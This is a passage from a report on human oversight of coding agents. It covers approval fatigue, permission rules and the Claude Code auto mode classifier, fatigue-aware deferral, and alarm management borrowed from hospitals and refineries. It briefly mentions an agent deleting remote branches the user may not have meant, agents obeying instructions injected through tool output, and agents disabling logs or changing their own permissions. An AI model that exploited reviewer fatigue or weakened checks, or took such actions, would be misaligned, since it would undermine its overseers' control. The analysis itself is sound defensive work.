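Yu and colleagues consider habituation under growing workload the best explanation, because reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But a comment usually means that the reviewer found something to discuss, so if the agents' code improved, comments would fall and approvals would rise without any loss of care. The study did not measure code quality directly, and all the agents it compared received updates while it ran. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though most of this was probably time in the queue. The study shows that review changes with experience, but not how much of the change is a mistake.

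### From too many requests to none

Claude Code users who tire of approval requests can write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing every command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files, so a developer who writes such a rule to run one harmless script also lets Claude Code delete a directory through Python without asking.

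Other shortcuts have a similar effect. About 62% of users had chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Some of those users may have been working in an isolated environment where an agent could do little damage, in which case skipping the checks was sensible. For the rest, a policy of asking about every command ended with the prompts turned off. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow-rules for this reason.

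In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user study with 16 participants, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests, and only three said they read requests carefully. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how a decision about one action can become a decision about all later ones. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission to approve similar actions automatically.

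*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine even to a user who reads it closely, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports show that uninformative requests are a separate problem from frequent ones. They can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no trouble.

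### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with ignored messages for much longer. When a clinician orders a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, the software interrupts with an alert. Here the computer checks the person's action, rather than the person checking the computer's. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that put override rates for such alerts at 49% to 96%. As with approval rates, a high figure doesn't prove carelessness, because clinicians often know something that the patient's record doesn't contain. But researchers have linked overrides to medication errors and deaths.

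People often call this alert fatigue, a term that Ancker and colleagues found too vague to test. They separated it into overload, which comes from too much work or too many uninformative alerts, and desensitisation, which is a fading response to the same alert over time. From 2010 to mid-2013, the 112 primary care clinicians they studied in and around New York City received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

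Workload, whether counted in patients or appointments, made no measurable difference to how often clinicians accepted alerts. Each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate for reminders, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was associated with a 10% lower rate. Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, since their acceptance rate was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

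If clinicians became desensitised to a new reminder, they would respond well to it at first and then less and less. Only one of the six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues could follow showed this pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and they suspect that responses fell because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

These findings fit learned expectation better than habituation, because acceptance was related to how uninformative the reminders were and not to how long each had been in use. But they are far from conclusive, since the clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have been habituated to the format before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians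 overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, but that isn't always a failure, because many of them may have been standing by their first decision.

Removing useless alerts can lower the override rate without making people pay more attention to the rest. At one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. If the pharmacists had overridden nearly all of the retired alerts, the overall rate would have fallen even if they treated the remaining alerts exactly as before. An approval rate can change for the same reason when a developer reduces the number of requests.

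Ancker and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, which is the closest evidence on notices. For each additional message per week, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content dropped by 41%. If that held however many messages people already received, three more a week would cut the odds to about a fifth of what they were. Remembering a message later is a stricter test than noticing it, but a supervisor who must understand an agent's work needs to remember some of what it did.

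Hospital staff escape alarms much as developers escape approval requests. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from patient monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff had deliberately disabled or avoided alarms. The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians typically said they quickly dismissed badly timed alerts, such as those that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. One participant felt no fatigue from the hospital's ineffective alerts because staff had stopped relying on them, a problem that a survey of how tired people feel would miss.

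### Browser warnings

Web browsers provide a more encouraging example. A warning about a dangerous site blocks the page until the user decides, so it works like an approval request. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million such warnings during ordinary use of Chrome and Firefox. They measured how often people continued to the site anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
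|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be an imitation that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded most of the browser warnings in the study, although years of laboratory studies had suggested that they wouldn't. The warnings they ignored most were about a site's identity. These were often false alarms, usually because someone had configured the site badly. Warnings about malicious software were nearly always correct and fairly rare. Chrome installations that showed any averaged about three over the five weeks of the study. By contrast, Anthropic says developers using Claude Code have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to approval requests.

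Chrome's rate of 70.2% is partly due to its repeating the warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times would have a rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also refused to let users through on some important sites, where they might have been more careful. But repetition may also have reduced users' attention. Half of the people who clicked through Chrome's most common identity error did so within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the less common error of an expired certificate. Users also clicked through the identity error more often, at 82% compared with 57%.

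Technical skill didn't reliably make people heed warnings. Among Firefox users, 35% of those on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, continued past phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks, although the pattern didn't hold for every kind of warning. If the pattern extends to coding agents, expertise may make developers better at judging a command but less inclined to read it.

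### Changing how a warning looks

If people ignore warnings because they all look the same, varying their appearance should help. Vance and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 15 people in a brain scanner viewed images of security warnings and ordinary software for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Some warnings always looked the same, while others gained a symbol, a red background or an animation. Brain activity and eye movements both indicated that attention declined within each day and over the week, recovering only partly overnight. The decline was slower for the warnings that changed.

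In the second experiment, 102 students spent three weeks downloading and ranking phone apps from a store the researchers had built. Before each download, the store showed which permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that asked to do one of four things, such as delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on the list. At first, they rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

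This is better evidence for habituation than the hospital records or Anthropic's experiment. Both groups saw warnings that listed permissions from the same set, and only the appearance differed. The rarity of forbidden permissions can't explain the decline either, since more than a third of the warnings listed one. But because the apps were safe, the students may have learned that ignoring a warning had no consequences, which could be why even the group with changing warnings became less careful.

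It is uncertain how long the benefit would last. It was still there after three weeks, but the researchers had to introduce new variations every four days. Each student saw an average of only 71 warnings in that time, about five per weekday, and had every night to recover. A developer who receives dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day could see that many in a day or two. At that rate, a designer would soon run out of new ways to make a request look different, and the developer would still have as many requests to read.

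## How many messages to send when the reader tires

Many filters score each action for risk and send the supervisor a message about every action above a threshold. A lower threshold leaves out fewer harmful actions but produces more messages. The extra messages take more of the supervisor's time, and a supervisor who tires may also miss harmful actions that they would have caught in a shorter queue.

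### The rule for a single message

The simplest rule considers messages one at a time, and sends a message if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of interrupting. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked this out for email alerts, which are notices, and built prototypes for Microsoft's Outlook 2000. People check their inbox eventually even without an alert, so an alert is worth only what they gain by learning the news sooner:

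value of a notice = expected loss per minute of delay × minutes until the person would have looked anyway

Suppose an agent deletes a directory, with a 2% chance of breaking something. If something broke, the agent keeps building on the mistake, and each minute before the developer finds out adds a minute of repair work. If the developer will next check the session in 90 minutes, an immediate notice saves an average of 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 minutes. The notice is worth sending if the interruption takes one minute of the developer's time, but not if it takes five because the developer is in the middle of writing code. If the next check were in 30 minutes, the notice would save only 0.6 minutes and wouldn't be worth sending in either case.

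A notice that doesn't justify an interruption now may be worth sending later. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, describes Horvitz's idea of bounded deferral, in which the software holds a message while the person is busy but delivers it after a time limit the person set in advance. Combining messages also helps. Ten notices worth half a minute each don't justify ten one-minute interruptions, but they do justify one summary that takes three minutes to read. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values this way can overestimate the benefit when the messages are about the same thing.

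The rule needs some adjustment for approval requests, which prevent harm only if the person refuses:

expected loss prevented = probability of harm × probability that the person refuses a harmful action × damage

The middle term depends on how many requests the person has already read. Each request therefore makes the reader slightly less reliable for all the requests that follow, an effect the single-message rule leaves out.

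### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, models this with a formula for the probability that a reviewer catches a harmful action:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the load, the number of approval requests the reviewer has received so far. C is their review capacity, the number they can judge before their judgement gets worse. The slope is how much reliability they lose with each request beyond C, and r_min is the lowest their reliability can go. Turan sets the slope to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 25 requests, has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th, and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

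Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, and the harmful ones are equally likely to come at any point. If every action goes to the reviewer, their average reliability is

(25 × 1 + 23.6 + 35 × 0.2) / 100 ≈ 0.56

where 23.6 is the sum of r(ℓ) for requests 26 to 65. The reviewer catches about 56% of the harmful actions. Now suppose a filter escalates only 30 actions, and these include 90% of the harmful ones. The reviewer's average reliability over 30 requests is 99%, so they catch 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The filter lets through a tenth of the harmful actions, but without it the reviewer would have let through more than four tenths.

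The other 70 requests cause this damage only because they are mixed in with the risky ones. A reviewer who read the 30 flagged actions first and then the rest would also catch about 37% of the remaining tenth of harmful actions, for a total of 93%. In this model, sorting messages by risk is better than leaving some out, if the reviewer has time for all of them. A developer who reads notices in batches could sort them first, but approval requests arrive one by one while the agent waits. Many harmless requests can use up the reviewer's capacity before a harmful one arrives.

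### What the simulation found

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately favouring hard cases such as disguised delete commands. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the others. On the assumption that the reviewer never errs and that failing to stop an action from the last group costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything. With a tiring reviewer, the least harm got through when the filter escalated 64% to 72% of actions:

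| Review capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Harm let through at that rate | Harm let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The order of the actions probably matters here too. If the harmful actions had been spread evenly through the queue, the formula would give 61%, 52% and 36% for the last column, so the harmful actions seem to have come somewhat late.

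The simulation had no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the decline instead of fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. To find out how much reviewers disagree about risk, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement between the roles was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious one. Human reviewers might disagree more or less than these roles did.

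The best escalation rates also don't apply to ordinary work. In the table, 83 of the 125 actions were harmful, meaning that they should have gone to a person. When only one action in a thousand is harmful, a good filter could escalate a far smaller share.

### When it is better to send everything

A filter can also make things worse. In the example with 100 actions, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches depends on the quality of the filter and on whether the reviewer tires:

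| What the filter escalates | Tiring reviewer | Reviewer who never tires or errs |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 56% | 100% |
| 30 actions, with 90% of the harmful ones | 89% | 90% |
| 30 actions, with 60% of the harmful ones | 59% | 60% |
| 30 actions chosen at random | 30% | 30% |

To beat full escalation, the 30 actions must include more than 56% of the harmful ones, nearly twice the share a random choice would include. If the reviewer never tires or errs, the filter can save time but can't improve detection.

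Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did. Lowering reliability by the same proportion at every point doesn't change which policy catches more, because both results fall by that proportion. The comparison depends on how steeply reliability falls relative to where it started. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If that decline was steady, a reviewer who tired at the same rate would catch 72% of harmful actions when reading all 100 messages, but only 69% with the better filter. The steeper relative decline among Anthropic's testers would favour the filter.

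An organisation needs to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracking how long reviewers spend on requests and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, they recommend that the system slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

### Learning to defer

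If a tired reviewer is less accurate than the software, the software may as well make the decision. Research on learning to defer studies how a system can choose between deciding a case itself and passing it to a person. According to Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, earlier systems passed on a case whenever the model was unsure. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that the person might be no better at that case, and proposed taking the person's accuracy into account as well. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when

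P(the person is right about this case) ≥ P(the model is right about this case)

For example, if a permission classifier has an 80% chance of being right about a deletion and the developer has a 95% chance, the classifier should ask the developer. If the developer's chance falls to 70% late in the session, it should stop asking.

Most of this research assumes that a person's accuracy stays constant. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption in a system called FALCON, which decides whether to pass a case to a person based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled. Because each case it passes on adds to the person's fatigue, the system can learn to save their attention for harder cases later. The designer can set a minimum and a maximum number of cases for the person. In tests on four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate overall than four earlier methods, but the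 people were simulated. When the simulated people hardly tired, dividing the work between person and model gave no improvement over leaving it all to one or the other.

FALCON relies on a typical fatigue curve. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) instead let the system learn how a particular person's accuracy changes over time and whether their recent answers were right. They simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real image annotators. For an annotator who got much worse partway through, accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 90.4% for a method that ignored time. The smallest gain among the three was from 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar improvements, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

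Most of the benefit came from knowing when in a session each annotator tended to do badly. Withholding all feedback on their answers worsened results by at most 0.36 percentage points, though feedback mattered more when an annotator departed from their usual pattern. A system that has stopped asking someone gets no feedback on their answers, so it can't tell when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest that it could occasionally defer a case to them to check.

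Alves and colleagues give each person a quota of cases instead of modelling a gradual decline in capacity. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each person is to be right about each case, then distributes a batch of cases to get the best overall result within those quotas. In tests with simulated teams of nine fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. A manager can change the quotas from day to day without retraining the system, which is useful when staff are away. But the method assumes that an analyst judges the last case in their quota as well as the first.

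These methods transfer only partly to supervising an agent. They need past cases with known right answers, which are hard to obtain when reviewers disagree about what counts as risky. They also treat the person only as a source of correct decisions, but a supervisor needs to understand the work too. A system optimized only for accuracy might stop consulting a tired developer, and Mou and colleagues warn that shifting cases to the model reduces human oversight if the model is wrong. FALCON's minimum would prevent a complete cut-off, but someone still has to choose that minimum.

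### False alarm budgets

A designer who can't quantify the harm of misses and interruptions can instead set a limit on the false alarm rate and design the filter to catch as many harmful actions as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, nearly all of them harmless, and the supervisor has time for about 100 false alarms, the limit is about 1%.

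A cap on the false alarm rate still implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Alves and colleagues calculated that, for their data on fraudulent bank account applications, maximising detection at a 5% false alarm rate amounts to treating a false alarm as 5.7% as bad as a miss. The cap also has to fall as agents do more work, because 1% of 20,000 actions is twice as many false alarms as 1% of 10,000. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity was scarce even before agents began proposing changes to code.

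Developers often judge a filter by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection when false alarms are limited. One monitor used a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. This can happen when a few harmless cases score very high and push the threshold above the scores of most harmful cases.

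In the same test, two other monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao considers the sample too small for firm conclusions about these monitors, but the results illustrate why a designer should check the false alarm rate on new cases.

False alarms also accumulate over a session. If each harmless action has an independent 5% chance of raising one, a session of ten actions has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 20 has a 64% chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over 300 actions, the rate per action would have to be about 0.017%, or one in nearly 6,000.

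Gao therefore sets the threshold using whole tasks instead of single actions. The designer records the highest score in each of a set of harmless tasks and chooses a threshold that few of these scores exceed. Guaranteeing a 5% budget with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks, and a 1% budget takes at least 299. The guarantee holds only if later tasks resemble the ones in the sample. It covers only false alarms, so even a filter that misses every harmful action can meet it.

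### How much review a reliability target needs

An organisation may instead start from how reliable the results have to be, and work out how much human review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for agents that finish a piece of work before a person decides whether to accept it, which is a form of approval request. The reliability of agent and reviewers together is

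R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of work that goes through without review, a is the agent's success rate on that share, and h is the success rate on work that reviewers check. If 70% of the work goes through unreviewed with 80% of it correct, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, overall reliability is 83%. To reach a target of 80%, the reviewers would have to get at least 80% right.

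Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. An answer went to review if the agent's stated confidence was below a threshold. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target accuracy of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. In the half of cases where each agent was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%.

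A coarse confidence score can make selective review impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the researchers' requirements could be met only by sending every answer to a person. Too little review can also leave a result uncertain. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated reliability of 76.2% with only 10.9% of its answers reviewed, but it didn't qualify because the researchers required 95% confidence that its true reliability was at least 76%. Better reviewers couldn't have fixed this because they would have seen so few of the answers.

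No people reviewed answers in this study either. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, however many they received. If the true figure were 80%, reliability would fall by 3.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Sonnet 5. The assumption is also more doubtful for GPT-5.4, because its reviewers would have about a third more cases to read and could tire more.

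## Rules that sort actions by their consequences

A designer can also set fixed rules for which kinds of event deserve a message. Refineries and chemical plants have used such rules the longest. Their rules govern alarms, while those in coding agents mostly govern approval requests.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the operators spent about five hours trying to keep the plant running. Meanwhile, pumps kept feeding flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel overflowed into the pipework leading to the flare, which burned off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

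Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds for two operators. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the control panel graphics gave them no proper overview of the process. The refinery had also neglected maintenance, modified the plant without assessing the consequences and kept a unit running that it should have shut down. With fewer alarms, the valve would still have been closed, but the operators might have had time to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it.

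Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of a problem like Milford Haven's at an Esso plant, where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by an engineering company, attributes such numbers partly to how easy alarms have become to add. Until the 1970s, each alarm took up space on a control panel, so engineers had to justify it. In a modern control system they can add one with a click, and many now use alarms for ordinary events. Notices from a coding agent are just as easy to add, since the same few lines of code can send one for every action.

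### How a plant decides what deserves an alarm

Three documents guide most of this work. EEMUA 191, an advisory guide from a British association of equipment users, first appeared in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and formed the basis of the international standard IEC 62682. Both standards set requirements. All three documents recommend alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews every alarm and records why it should exist.

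The team first writes down what counts as an alarm, how to set priorities and who is responsible for the system. It then measures how the existing alarms perform, and finally checks whether each one needs a timely response from the operator, which is a condition in IEC 62682's definition of an alarm. ABB concludes that normal events such as "pump stopped" or "valve closed" should not be alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need enough time to respond before the situation gets worse.

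For each alarm that passes, the team records the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the corrective action and the time available. For a high level in a tank, the team might record that the outlet is probably blocked, that the tank will overflow if nobody acts, and that the operator has ten minutes to close the inlet. If nobody can name a corrective action, the message belongs in a log or on a separate list.

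Priority depends on how serious the consequence is and how quickly the operator must act. The standards suggest that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At a Solvay chemical plant in Texas, most alarms had been "critical" by default, so the priorities didn't help operators decide where to look first.

The team also looks for several alarms that report the same problem. One fault can spread through connected equipment and set off many more alarms, as *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis* describes. According to *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, one analysis of a three-day alarm flood showed that two alarms would have been enough. A simple remedy is to make one alarm depend on another signal. For example, low pressure after a pump matters if the pump is running but is normal if someone has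 switched it off, so the software can check the pump's status before it sounds the alarm.

Suppressing related alarms has its own risk, because two alarms that normally duplicate each other may carry different information during a fault, since the relationships between measurements can change with operating conditions, as Soares, Pinto and de Souza (2016) found in *Alarm management practices in natural gas processing plants*. When engineers combine alarms, Soares and colleagues recommend keeping the originals visible on a second screen.

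Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it temporarily, typically until a time limit expires. When a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, however, the choice is permanent for that command in that project, according to Anthropic's documentation. A time limit would make the user reconsider, but it would also add an occasional request.

### Recommended rates and results

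The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' organisation, collects targets from the three documents. Its EEMUA figures come from the 2013 edition, which EEMUA has since replaced.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
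| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed active for about a day or more | Under 5 (IEC and ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. At Milford Haven, the operators received 250 alarms every ten minutes. Even if they had shared the alarms equally, each would have received more than 12 times the recommended maximum.

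The average of one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover, so it limits the operator's workload rather than the amount they read. The IChemE Safety Centre also warns that the targets come from large plants with central control rooms and that other industries should adjust them.

Rationalisation can greatly reduce the number of alarms. *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, by Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, describes the results at the Solvay plant, where the three worked as engineers. Before the review, old alarms filled three or four pages of the operators' display, and the plant kept the alarm horn off because it sounded so often. Key equipment sometimes shut down without anyone noticing. A team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months. Afterwards, the alarm load was 84% lower,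 only 10 to 12 alarms were active at a time, and the horn was back on.

The review took less time than one would expect from these numbers. The team met twice a month for at most five and a half hours, or about 66 hours in total and 26 seconds per alarm. It presumably handled many similar alarms together. *Specialty chemical producer executes successful DIY alarm rationalization*, a case study of another plant by the consultancy exida, describes a team that got through more than 900 alarms a day by copying its decisions to similar equipment. That plant cut its enabled alarms from 17,188 to 4,773.

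Soares and colleagues report that work at three gas plants cut alarm activations by 74% over three years. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues found more than 450 alarms an hour per operator at a new section of a Kuwaiti refinery, and report that the rate fell more than thirtyfold after rationalisation. A thirtieth of 450 is 15 an hour, or 2.5 every ten minutes, which the IChemE Safety Centre would still rate as poor. Some of the reduction may have come from the refinery settling down after start-up.

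A lower alarm count doesn't prove that operators respond better, since deleting useful alarms would also lower it. ABB provides somewhat more relevant evidence from an Egyptian gas plant, where alarms fell from 400 to 8 every ten minutes and shutdowns from 25 to 6 a year. But ABB led that project and sells such services, and there was no comparison plant. Scofield and colleagues say operators now notice equipment failures quickly, but they give no figures.

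### The same questions for an agent's actions

Most of a coding agent's actions are like a "valve closed" event in a control room. They are normal and need no response, so an engineer would not set alarms for them. But an agent's supervisor can also stop some actions before they happen, and for these the designer has to consider what the action could do.

The first question is whether someone can undo the action, because the supervisor has to hear about an irreversible action before it happens. The possible damage also depends on how far the effect reaches, which could be one folder, the developer's computer, a company's shared systems or the internet. The action may also affect people who never agreed to the risk and whose work the developer may not know about.

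The fourth question is whether the user authorised the action. Authorisation can make a message unnecessary, even though it doesn't make a deletion any easier to reverse. A developer who has asked the agent to delete a particular folder has already approved the deletion, so the agent doesn't need to request approval.

These questions lead to different treatment for five common actions. One option is a digest, which summarises many actions in a single message, for example at the end of a session.

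| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach and other people affected | Does an ordinary coding task authorise it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | It changes nothing | None | Yes | Log |
| Edit a file inside the project | Usually, with version control | The project, and colleagues once they accept the change | Yes | Digest |
| Install a package | Partly | The developer's computer, and possibly beyond | Yes, if the project already lists the package | Notice |
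| Delete a remote branch | Only if a copy exists | Colleagues who use the branch | Only if the user clearly asked for it | Approval request |
| Send private data outside | No | Whoever receives the data, and anyone the data concerns | Rarely | Prohibition |

Reading a file is usually harmless, but an agent that has read a password can't be made to forget it within the same session. A designer could therefore forbid access to files that hold passwords and log all other reads. Anthropic's example settings for Claude Code similarly deny access to a file that commonly holds secret keys.

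Edits inside the project are easy to reverse if the developer uses version control, which stores earlier versions of the files. Version control can't restore work the developer never saved to it, so an edit that overwrites such work should get more than a line in a digest.

A package is software written by someone else, and installing it can run code immediately. Removing the package later doesn't undo what that code did. A project's manifest is the file that lists the software it needs. If the package is already listed there, the developer has effectively accepted it and a notice is enough. An approval request is safer for a package that the agent chose itself.

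In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, which are separate lines of work stored on a shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A useful approval request would name the branches and show which contain work that exists nowhere else.

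Once private data has left the company, nobody can reliably get it back. A mistaken approval would do so much harm that it makes sense to forbid the agent from sending the data, even with approval. The developer can still send the file personally, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking to approve a request.

These rules would remove many messages. In the session of 300 actions, about 163 were file operations or setup and progress tracking, which would go to the log or the digest if all the files were inside the project. The other 137 were mostly shell commands, which need further rules because a command can do almost anything.

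Suppose the supervisor wanted no more than one message every ten minutes, as in a control room. At 60 actions an hour, the session lasts five hours, so the limit allows 30 messages. Sending one for each of the remaining 137 actions would produce more than four times that many. The limit is probably too strict for notices, which take seconds to read, but more reasonable for approval requests that require some investigation.

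A team can test its rules on past agent logs before using them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests doing this with alarms, by taking the past month or year of them and working out how many would have sounded under the proposed changes. The team should also check which known mistakes the rules would have left unreported. Otherwise it may choose rules only because they produce the fewest messages.

### Fixed rules in Claude Code

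Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers in a similar way, but only to decide whether they may run. The first tier contains tools that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching text, and any actions the user has allowed. The second contains edits to files inside the project, which run without further checks because the developer can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the permission classifier.

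The first two tiers are fixed rules in the ordinary sense. The classifier also starts from written rules, but a model interprets them. Anthropic provides more than twenty rules for what to block, in four groups:

- **Destruction and leaks:** deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside.
- **Weaker security:** switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Untrusted sources and destinations:** running code from an unknown project or searching for passwords to use.
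- **Skipped reviews and harm to others:** putting changes straight into the shared main version or altering jobs that the agent didn't create.

Most of these rules follow from the four questions, but the security group includes a risk the questions don't cover. Switching off a log is easy to reverse and may affect only one computer, but the supervisor would lose the record of whatever the agent did next. The agent should therefore report it even when its direct effects are small.

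Auto mode also has what Anthropic calls hard denials, which cover actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these, even at the user's request. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

Besides allow rules, users can write rules that deny an action or require approval for it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then approval rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If a developer allows every command for the version control program Git but denies the one that uploads changes, Claude Code blocks that command. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules apply even in the mode that bypasses permission requests.

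A designer could use the same tiers for reporting, with the first going to the log and the second to a digest.

### Where fixed rules fail

The same command can be routine or destructive depending on what it acts on. Uploading code to a team's private repository is ordinary work, but uploading it to a public one may reveal company secrets. A Git command that resets the project to its last saved version may erase a day's work if there are unsaved changes, but otherwise does little harm. A rule based only on the command treats routine and destructive uses alike, so it will either send the supervisor needless requests or let harmful actions through.

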